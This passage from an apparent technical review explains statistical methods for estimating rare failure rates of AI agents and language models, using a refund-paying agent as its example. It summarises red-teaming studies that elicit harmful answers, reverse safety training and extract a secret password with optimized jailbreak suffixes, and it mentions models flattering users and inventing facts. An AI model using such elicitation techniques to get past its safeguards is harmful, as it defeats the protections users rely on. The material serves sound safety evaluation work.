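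The team also tested a real car on two tracks, with the car reacting to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the chosen precision of plus or minus 30% after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic. In simulation, one version of the training method produced more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate, so frequent failures don't prove that a proposal is good.

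Unlike Kim and colleagues, Feng's team took their target distribution from recorded behaviour. But their tests varied only the road's shape and the moving vehicles, two of the six layers engineers use to describe a driving scenario, so a crash that happens only in fog would not appear in the results. The same research group treats realistic traffic as a separate problem in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, and describes a faithful simulator as a prerequisite for accelerated testing.

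Later work has made the proposals more flexible. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the approach to adaptive testing. Delecki and colleagues let the proposal depend on the system's state at each moment. In aviation, Moss and colleagues fit a statistical model that takes little compute to a small number of tests, then apply importance sampling to that model. They used this method on a neural network that detects runways, to supplement the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

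### Weights for free text

Feng and colleagues could calculate every weight because each car chose from a short list of moves with known probabilities. A customer can write anything, and nobody knows the probability of any particular message. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Wu and Hilton introduced importance sampling over language-model inputs in 2025. The paper also notes that a method that searches for failures by making small random changes to images is hard to apply to text because text is discrete.

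Exact probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, because a long message multiplies small differences. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. Suppose one language model represents real customers and another serves as the proposal, and the logarithm of the weight varies independently by about 0.22 per word. Over 100 words its variance is 5, and 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of only about 10,000 × e⁻⁵, or 67.

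The company can avoid this by calculating weights from recorded factors instead of words. It draws the factors z, such as the currency and the age of the order, from an altered profile π_Q(z), and the generator writes a message to match. If real customers write message x with probability r(x | z) and the generator writes it with probability q(x | z), the full weight is

w(x) = [π(z)/π_Q(z)] × [r(x | z)/q(x | z)].

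The company knows the first bracket, so it weights by that and leaves out the second. This exactly reverses the deliberate oversampling, so after enough tests the estimate matches what the generator would have given with the factors in their real proportions. It does not correct for differences between the generator's messages and customers' messages. If the agent fails on 1% of real hard requests but only 0.5% of the generator's clearer versions, the estimated contribution of that stratum will be half the true one. The bounds from the previous section still apply to this error.

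Strata work the same way, but with a few broad groups instead of many combinations of factors. The shares of broad groups are easier to measure, but the generator can more easily produce the wrong mix of requests within each group. If the logs contain enough hard requests, the company can sample those instead of generating them, which removes the second bracket. A stratum that makes up one request in 1,000 would supply 10,000 real requests a month.

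A classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated requests could also estimate the missing ratio. If the classifier gives a request the probability c of being real, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). A request with c = 20% gets a ratio of 0.25, and one with c = 99.9% gets 999. If the second probability should have been 99.8%, the correct ratio is 499, so an error of 0.1 percentage points roughly doubles the weight. The ratios are least reliable for simulators that a classifier can easily tell from real users, because a few unusual messages then account for most of the total weight.

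In Uesato and colleagues' method, the tester draws real requests at random and keeps each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure. This requires no text probabilities. If the predictor gives 1% for hard requests and one in a million for easy ones, the tester keeps one hard request in 10 and one easy request in 1,000. If 0.1% of real traffic is hard, about 9% of the suite will be. Each result is weighted by the average of √f over all requests divided by √f(x), which is 0.011 for hard requests and 1.1 for easy ones. The predictor has to screen about 900 requests for every test, but this adds little compute if running the predictor takes much less than running the agent. Only the requests that are kept need a verified decision.

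### Signs of a bad proposal

The company should calculate the effective sample size for the failures alone as well as for the whole suite. If 99 of 100 failures have a weight of 0.05 and one has a weight of 10, the effective sample size for the failures is only 2.2, and the one heavy failure contributes two-thirds of the estimate. A jump in the estimate when a new failure is found is another sign that the estimate depends too heavily on a few failures.

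The average weight over all tests should be close to 1. If it settles at 0.8, the proposal never draws the kinds of requests that make up a fifth of real traffic. But missing a type that makes up one request in 10,000 would lower the average only to 0.9999, a change too small to notice.

The effective sample size also looks healthy when the sample misses such a type, because a request that never appears has no weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that poor coverage can cause extreme weights or a collapsed estimate even when the proposal produces many failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found large errors when failures took several forms that their proposal over model outputs didn't always reproduce.

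Evaluators can check the estimate by repeating it with a different proposal, such as one learned from another model's mistakes. Both should give the same failure rate within their sampling error, even if one produces many more raw failures. If they clearly disagree, at least one covers the failures badly, but two proposals that miss the same type of request will still agree.

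## Running each task and grading the outcome

Weighting corrects the mix of requests in the suite. The company still has to decide how many times to run the agent on each request and how to recognise a wrong payment.

### What a single run can't distinguish

The three agents in the opening section each make about 100 wrong payments a month, and running each request once isn't enough to tell them apart. Agent A fails every time on one request in 100,000, agent B fails 1% of the time on one request in 1,000, and agent C has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each request.

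The company can find out which agent it has by rerunning the requests that failed. Requests turn up among the failures in proportion to their elicitation probability p(x), so the chance that a failed request fails again is

r = E[p(x)²] / E[p(x)].

Each time the company reruns a failed request, the chance of another failure is 100% for agent A, 1% for agent B and 1 in 100,000 for agent C. A few reruns are enough to identify agent A. Over 300 reruns, agent B has a 95% chance of failing at least once more, and agent C has a 0.3% chance. The company has to leave the original failure out of the count, because it chose the request for having failed. If it included that failure and agent C passed every rerun, agent C would appear to fail on that request once in 301 runs, over 300 times its real rate.

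The three agents need different repairs. Something in the request causes Agent A's mistakes, such as a policy clause that the agent misreads. Developers can look for the cause, and a clean run on the same request after the repair is good evidence that the repair worked. For Agent C, developers have no faulty request to study, but the company can make the agent's output less random or add a check before each payment, such as the second run described in the opening section.

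With agent B, a second run also helps, and developers can look for what the vulnerable requests have in common. After repairing a request, they need about 300 runs without a failure to show, by the rule of three, that it fails less than 1% of the time. The company should also limit resubmissions, since a customer who sends one of agent B's vulnerable requests 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one wrong payment.

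Real models have low but nonzero failure rates on many individual prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every request once, always choosing its most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single run and to 74.0% at least once in the 10,000 runs. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With few runs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 runs it had given them to more.

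### Dividing the budget between requests and runs

Suppose the company tests T requests and runs the agent R times on each. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

(1/T) [V + W/R],

where V is the variance of p(x) between requests and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the variance between runs of the same request. If a new request costs as much as k runs, the best number of runs per request is

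R = √(kW/V) ≈ √(k(1 − r)/r).

The approximation holds when the rerun rate r is much larger than the overall failure rate. An evaluator can therefore use r to decide how to divide the budget as well as what to repair.

Suppose a new request costs $2.50, mostly to pay a person to verify the right decision, and a run costs 10 cents, so k = 25. For agent B, with r = 1%, the best plan is about 50 runs per request. The table shows the standard error of the estimated failure rate, as a percentage of the true rate, for a budget of $100,000.

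| Runs per request | Different requests | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,500 | 161% | 161% | 161% |
| 10 | 28,600 | 187% | 62% | 59% |
| 50 | 13,300 | 274% | 47% | 39% |
| 500 | 1,900 | 725% | 79% | 32% |

The plan that suits agent B works poorly for agent A. With 50 runs per request, the company would run the agent 667,000 times and still have an 88% chance of testing no request that agent A fails on. A company that doesn't know r should start with one run per request and rerun any request that fails. A pilot of random requests will probably produce no failures, so the company may have to measure r on the hard requests from the previous section and assume that other failures behave similarly.

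Small changes in wording are another reason to test more requests. The same researchers had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to a model called Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the change somewhat, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Even a very precise failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of how often the model will fail when a customer words the request differently.

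### Sampling from an altered model

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 on a single request, with a standard error of 10% of that rate, takes 10 million ordinary runs. Importance sampling can reduce this number when applied to the answers instead of the requests. The tester samples answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. These weights can be exact, unlike those for customers' messages, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes.

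*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used a tenth of its harmful requests to choose among many altered versions of the model. A version that differs too much from the original produces extreme weights, while one that differs too little rarely fails. Estimates from 1,000 altered runs generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary runs. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and say that 500 are enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts when asked leading questions. The reduction in runs was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

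The evidence is weak for rates much below 1 in 10,000. A failure with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the 10,000 ordinary runs used as a reference. If it appears, the reference rate is at least ten times too high. The researchers excluded requests with no failures in those runs from the comparison.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested much rarer events. Its method trains the altered model step by step, using a score that rises as the event becomes more likely and a penalty for moving too far from the original. Training needs no examples of the event. In the main test, the event was a chosen token (a word or part of a word) appearing in a short text. The researchers could calculate accurate reference rates from the model's own next-token probabilities, even for tokens that never appeared.

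For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 runs were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. Ordinary sampling needed 92 million runs. Including training, the method used about 1/950 as much computation as ordinary sampling. A factor of ten is a loose standard, though. For the refund company, the estimate could be anywhere between 10 and 1,000 wrong payments a month.

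Training also makes the method inefficient for more common events. For an event with a rate of 0.26%, it took about 59 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. The method reduced computation less when an event required three tokens. For the rarest such events, it reduced computation by a factor of 35 when the tokens had to be in a fixed order and 11 when they could be in any order. Events that can happen in more ways are harder because the altered model has to produce all of those ways. The tests used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and fairly simple events. A refund mistake would need its own guiding score.

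Testers can also estimate a model's rare failure rate by blending it with a less safe model and extrapolating from blends that fail more often. Pernice and Aranguri combined the next-token predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant and measured how often different blends complied with a harmful request. Below 50% compliance, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share rose. If an equal blend complied 10% of the time and a blend with three-quarters of the original complied 1% of the time, extending the line would give an estimate of 0.1% for the original alone.

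They report needing up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. However, they measured how well the method separated requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never answered. That doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are. They also say that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked their estimated failure rates against direct measurements, using models from before and after safety training. Their method reverses and exaggerates the change made by safety training, so that failures become common. It then estimates the slope of the trend in failures from the token probabilities of the failures in a single batch. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the measured rates. For rates down to about 1 in 100,000, the method took up to about 1,000 graded runs, plus a scan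 that needed no grading.

All these methods require access to the model's weights or its full next-token probabilities. If the refund company buys its model through an ordinary paid interface, the company can't use the methods itself and has to ask the developer to run the tests.

### Following promising partial answers

Testers can also get by with fewer runs without altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation. The method starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total probability, and pauses them at set points. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Every group gets about the same number of continuations, which split the group's probability equally.

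Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous. The method replaces these ten with 500 copies and reduces the other 990 to 500. The ten held 1% of the probability, so each copy gets 0.002%. If five of the copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 0.01%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce only one failure in every ten batches of 1,000. The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it vary more. The copies share their opening words, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 separate answers.

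In the main experiment, a small model wrote children's stories, and a toxic story counted as a failure. More than a million ordinary runs from one story opening gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, based on only about 13 failures. Liu and colleagues then made 40 estimates with about 14,000 runs each. The best grouping for this opening used the model's internal activity early in the story and a toxicity score later. It was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, but its estimates still had a standard deviation 1.6 times the failure rate. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times.

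Liu and colleagues also ran the altered-model method from *Estimating Tail Risks* on this opening. The method's estimates had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000, compared with about 2.94 for ordinary sampling with the same number of runs, so the method was about 0.6 times as efficient. The earlier savings of 10 to 20 times therefore don't hold for every model and prompt.

The weighted method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. On another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures more than six times as common. When they reused the old samples, the best versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference rate, while estimates from two methods that target the original failure were about 60% too low. An altered model trained to produce one kind of wrong payment may similarly miss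 other kinds that count as wrong only under a new refund policy.

### Changing finished answers step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a finished answer. Their method, path sampling, cuts the answer at some point and has the original model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours answers with the rare property, and repeats the process many times. If φ(x) is a score for answer x, the method samples from a distribution proportional to

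e^(−λφ(x)) p(x),

where p(x) is the answer's ordinary probability. A positive λ favours low scores and a negative λ high ones. The researchers sample with several values of λ, so that some chains stay near typical answers and others reach extreme ones, then combine all the samples with weights that undo the bias.

They applied this to a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories, and estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read and how often its answers are unusually probable or improbable. They chose a small model so they could also generate millions of ordinary samples, enough to check the method on the less extreme scores.

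*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* later tested path sampling on its token events, using 1.38 times the computation its own method used per estimate. Path sampling was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Each new answer keeps the beginning of the last one, which makes it hard to reach failures that begin very differently. This comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and the events it used suit that method's guiding score.

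All of these methods save less when estimating the overall failure rate than when estimating the failure rate on a single request. Suppose one of them makes each run of agent B as informative as 15 ordinary runs, at no extra cost. The best plan then uses 13 runs per request instead of 50, and the $100,000 budget covers about 26,000 requests. The standard error falls by only about half, from 47% to 24%, because most of the variance still comes from the choice of requests. The method saves nothing for agent A.

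### Single tokens and exactly specified inputs

Wu and Hilton studied a narrower problem in which only the input is random. They specify the exact distribution of inputs, have the model always output its most likely next token, and estimate how often that output is one particular token. As with agent A's requests, each input either always or never produces that token, so running the same input again gives no new information.

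*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* re-examined this problem in July 2026, for rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target token, but for the rarest tokens they often find none and estimate the rate as zero. Another of their methods records the model's internal activations, splits each into a part that favours the token and a remainder, and recombines the parts, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. This avoids estimates of zero but treats the two parts as independent, and it tends to overestimate the rarest rates.

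The re-evaluation adds a method that estimates the event's rate through intermediate levels. If one activation in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, the rate after six levels is 1 in a million. The method samples from a fitted model of the activations, so errors in that fit affect the estimate.

The ranking of these methods depends on how the evaluator scores mistakes. If overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally, the new method did better than the recombination method on two of three small models and about as well on the third. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss,

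q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1,

where q is the true rate and q̂ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs only 1.4. Under this kind of loss, the recombination method can win because it errs on the high side. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which Wu and Hilton avoided by adjusting the estimates with the help of the true rates. A company wouldn't know those rates, or the exact distribution of its customers' messages.

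### When most flags are false alarms

All these methods count outcomes that a grader flags as failures. Suppose the company's grader flags 90% of wrong payments and 1 in 10,000 correct decisions, so it judges 99.99% of all decisions correctly. In a month with 10 million requests and 100 wrong payments, it flags 90 of the wrong payments and about 1,000 correct decisions. About 92% of the flags are therefore false, and the raw failure rate is about eleven times the true rate.

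Let s be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the true failure rate. The share of outcomes that the grader flags is

m = sp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives the correction

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The table shows what the company would report for a month with 100 wrong payments.

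| How the company counts | Wrong payments reported |
|---|---|
| Every flag | 1,090 |
| Formula with the exact false-alarm rate | 100 |
| Formula with a false-alarm rate 10% too low | 211 |
| Formula with a false-alarm rate 10% too high | −11 |
| Human review of every flag | 90 |

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f becomes a large error in p, while a 10% error in s changes the estimate of p by only about 10%. To keep the error in p caused by f to 10%, the company must know f to within about 0.9% of its value. For that, it must observe about 12,000 false alarms, which requires grading more than 120 million decisions it already knows are correct. With a perfect grader, it could have measured p directly to the same precision with 10 million tests.

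Even if the company knew the false-alarm rate f exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would raise the number of tests needed from 10 million to about 135 million. The false-alarm rate may also change with the mix of requests, for instance if the grader wrongly flags foreign orders more often.

Importance sampling over answers doesn't remove this bias. The weights restore false alarms to their real frequency along with the failures, so the estimate converges to m instead of p. Running one request many times also makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a model refuses a harmful request 10,000 times, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one refusal. The grader in *Estimating Tail Risks* was probably more reliable than that on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests, but some of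 those flags could still be false.

Oversampling dangerous requests helps. In the previous section's hard stratum, the agent wrongly pays 1% of requests, so only about 1% of the grader's flags there are false. But on easy requests, one false alarm in 10,000 tests would raise the estimate by about 1,000 wrong payments a month.

### Reviewing every flag

If people review every flag, the company no longer needs to know the grader's false-alarm rate. At two minutes each, 1,090 flags take about 36 hours. The reviewers need to be accurate, because they see about eleven false alarms for every real failure. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, they add 50 to the count of wrong payments.

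They should also check the expected decision for each flagged request. If that decision is wrong, the agent will appear to fail every time it answers correctly, just like agent A. Rerunning the request can't reveal this mistake, but one person can correct it for all the runs at once.

Reviewers don't find the ten wrong payments that the grader missed. They would have to read about 3 million unflagged decisions for a 95% chance of finding one. The company can instead estimate the grader's detection rate by giving it known wrong payments. If it flags 90 out of 100, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 94%. Dividing the 90 confirmed failures by 0.9 then gives the correct total of 100.

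This works only if the known failures resemble the real ones. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong payments a month. Half involve split deliveries, and the grader misses all of these because it confuses the deliveries just as the agent does. It flags 90% of the other half, or 45. If the company's test cases contain no split deliveries, the company will still measure a detection rate of 90%, divide 45 by 0.9, and report 50 wrong payments instead of 100.

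A more sensitive setting could catch more of the failures that the grader partly detects. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 correct decisions, reviewers would need over 300 hours to read about 10,000 flags. The grader might still miss the split deliveries. A program that recalculates each refund from the order records could catch them if its rules handle split deliveries correctly.

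## Extrapolating beyond the largest test that was run

Even with a perfect grader, the refund company can test only a small fraction of the 10 million requests its agent decides each month. If the agent passes all 1,000 requests in a test, it may have come closer to a wrong payment on some than on others. Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set will be, much as storm modellers extend a curve beyond the strongest wind on record.

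### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, p, and has six steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. Treat the i-th highest as the level that a share S = i/(m + 1) of all queries reaches.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative.
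5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n reaches is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests and finds that the top 1% reach p = 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach p = 0.001. The scores at these two points are −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 each time requests become ten times rarer. Two more steps give a score of −1.36 for one request in 100,000. The line therefore predicts that the agent will wrongly pay the worst of 100,000 requests with a probability of about 2%.

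The company cares more about the total number of wrong payments than about the worst request. Adding up p along the same line gives about 54 wrong payments a month from the riskiest 1% of requests. About 30 of these come from the riskiest 0.1%, so more than half of the total depends on the part of the line beyond the data.

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three distributions that the maximum of many random draws can approach. Fitting a straight line assumes that the tail of the scores falls exponentially, like a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues expect this because a language model's training loss falls predictably with more optimization, and drawing more queries in search of the worst one resembles optimization. This analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove that the tail is straight, so the case for the method rests mainly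 on how well it forecasts.

Measuring small probabilities by sampling takes many runs, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model gives one specific answer instead. They also suggest sampling less from queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes using its own estimates as inputs to the forecast.

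### Forecasts for model-written queries

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each chemical or agent. The team removed queries that already contained a keyword from the answer, then calculated the probability that each remaining query would produce one specific harmful sentence.

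They fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, using all the queries in each set instead of just the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Result | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
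|---|---|---|
| Error for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for how often queries exceed a chosen risk level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error for the chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Misses this large are possible because some of the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. Larger fitting sets reduced the average error, from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

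The method did better in an experiment closer to ordinary use. The team sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer containing the keyword. The average error for the worst query was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the fitting set would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47. When the highest probability was below 50% in the fitting set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four. These probabilities were much higher than those in the main experiment, so the forecasts had less room for error.

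In all these tests, the queries used to fit the line and the queries used to check it came from the same generator. The line often predicted the risk in a larger sample of that generator's queries, but Jones and colleagues did not study how well it predicts risk when real users' queries differ. They hope that past usage will represent future usage for many risks, but note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

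The generator can also affect the slope of the line. In one example, queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher worst-query risk than those written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the risk rose faster as the number of queries grew. A developer would therefore get different forecasts for the same model under test depending on which of the two wrote the queries.

The longest forecasts covered less than three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. The refund company's forecast would have to cover four, from 1,000 requests to 10 million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they didn't test this because generating and scoring so many would be too expensive.

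### Why the forecast is usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain where the errors come from. If Q̂ is the forecast score and Y is the highest score in deployment, then

Q̂ − Y ≈ T + C − G,

where T is the rank term, C the curvature term and G the occupancy term. A positive total means that the forecast is too high. The approximation is good for tails close to exponential but leaves a sizeable remainder for power-law tails and tails with a maximum.

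The rank term comes from the shares assigned in step 3. In a set of 1,000 requests, the method treats the highest score as a one-in-1,001 event. But chance sometimes puts a much rarer request in the set, so the average rarity of the top request, taken on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The tenth-highest averages one in 105, much closer to its assigned rarity of one in 100. The top score is therefore too high, on average, for its assigned rarity, which tilts the line upwards.

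The error grows as the line extends. Suppose the tail is exactly straight, as in the refund example, and the true p for one request in 100,000 is 2%. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the average forecast score from 1,000 requests would correspond to about 5%. For one request in a million, the forecast would be about 13% when the true value is 5%. These overestimates agree with Jones and colleagues' findings that only 34% of their forecasts were too low and that overestimates grow with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum inferred the assigned shares from a graph, because the original paper doesn't state them.

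Assigning slightly different shares to the top scores can remove this average bias but not the random error, because another 1,000 requests from the same traffic would still give a different line.

The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as requests become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. A storm modeller who wrongly assumes ξ = 0 makes the same kind of error. More tests can reveal curvature within the range they cover, but not beyond it.

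### A rare type missing from the fitting set

The occupancy term appears when deployment contains a rare, risky type of request that the fitting set happens to lack. The line then describes only the common types, and the forecast can be far too low. If the rare type makes up a share ε of requests, the chance that m fitting requests contain none and n deployment requests contain at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

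In the earlier example, split deliveries made up one request in 10,000, and the agent wrongly paid 10% of them. With 1,000 requests for fitting and 100,000 in deployment, there is a 90% chance that split deliveries appear in deployment but not in the fitting sample. Suppose this happens, and the agent is very reliable on all other requests: the 1% most likely to fail have a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and the 0.1% most likely to fail have a p of at least 10⁻⁷. The fitted line then predicts a p of about 4 in a million for the worst of 100,000 requests. The true value is 10%, over 20,000 times as high, and the upward bias from the rank term is far too small to make up the difference.

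A larger fitting set helps only if it contains enough requests of the rare type. A single split delivery among the top ten scores would change the slope sharply, so the forecast would depend on whether the company happened to draw one. The company would have to score well over 100,000 requests for split deliveries to reliably fill the top ten. If the generator never writes split deliveries, enlarging the fitting set won't help.

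Agent A from the opening section always fails on a few requests, and the requests it handles correctly give no sign of those failures. Agent C has the same small p on every request, so a company that could measure p accurately would not need to extrapolate. The method is most useful for agents between these extremes, whose riskiest common requests resemble the rare ones that cause most failures.

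### Training a model to make its failures forecastable

No forecaster can recover information that the common requests don't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small fitting set and a large deployment set, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. Without a safeguard, training can improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In one test, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, they therefore blocked the parts of each training update that would raise a task's risk score.

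In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32% carried suffixes optimized to extract the password. A set of 44 prompts used to fit the forecast usually contained none of these suffixes, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The original forecast was typically off by a factor of nearly 100. Training reduced its squared error by a factor of about 60 on held-out passwords. Training only to reduce risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

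Training also lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. This probability covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of the untrained and trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none.

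In the second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, and the common layouts had none. A fitting set of 96 layouts contained an average of 0.15 layouts with many traps, compared with about three in a deployment set of 1,920. Training for a better forecast reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher rewards. After a further correction to each forecast, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training.

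Schwarzer and Niekum built rare types into both experiments, so the results show how large the occupancy error can be but not how common it is. They also tested a distribution shift in the password game. When the fitting prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts came from the others, the original squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which means the typical miss grew from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Training on the same mismatch removed nearly all of the error, but it required examples of the deployment prompts. A company with those examples could first use them to correct its generator.

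### Toxic prompts from real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They computed the risk score from the probability that a model begins its response with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven.

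In one example, a line fitted to the 50 highest of 250 scores was used to forecast the highest of 2,050 others. The forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only eight times as large as the first. This example was chosen to illustrate a large error, and it was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts. Training designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 sets.

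These results matter for the refund company because the prompts came from real users and nobody had planted a rare type among them. The forecast was too low even though the rank term usually pushes it up, so these tails probably steepen or contain rare, riskier types. However, the evidence covers only one dataset and one narrow behaviour. An earlier version of the paper applied the method to other scores on WildChat, including response length, and those forecasts were usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suggested that these scores approach a maximum, which a straight-line forecast would exceed. The company therefore can't assume the forecast errs on the safe side or apply one correction factor to every kind of failure.

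### Varying the fit and holding out data

The company can first vary the number of top scores in the fit. Suppose the tail is exactly straight and the ten highest of 1,000 scores give the forecast of 2% for one request in 100,000. The slope has a standard error of at least about 1/√10, or 32%, and the line must extend from the top 1% to the top 0.001%, so the 95% range for the forecast is roughly 0.1% to 10%. Using the top 50 scores would narrow the range to about 0.5% to 6%, but only if the tail is straight from the top 5% up. If the forecast moves steadily in one direction as the company adds scores, the tail is probably curved.

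The value of p for the worst request also depends partly on chance. Even if the company knew the line exactly, p for the worst of 100,000 requests would fall between about 1% and 9% in 95% of samples. A range for the worst request should account for this variation as well as for the uncertain slope.

Next, the company can compare tail shapes. The table shows three curves that pass through the same two points, p = 0.0001 for the top 1% of requests and p = 0.001 for the top 0.1%. The first curve assumes that the scores ψ follow a normal distribution in the tail. The second is the Gumbel-tail line, and the third assumes that p rises tenfold each time requests become ten times rarer.

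| Rarity of the request | Normal tail | Gumbel-tail line | Straight line in log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5% | 5% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 4.4% | 11% | Impossible |

The third curve must bend somewhere, because a probability can't exceed 100%, but the first 1,000 requests don't show where. Even the first two curves differ by a factor of 2.5 for a month's 10 million requests. The company should therefore report how much the estimate varies between plausible curve shapes, alongside the sampling range.

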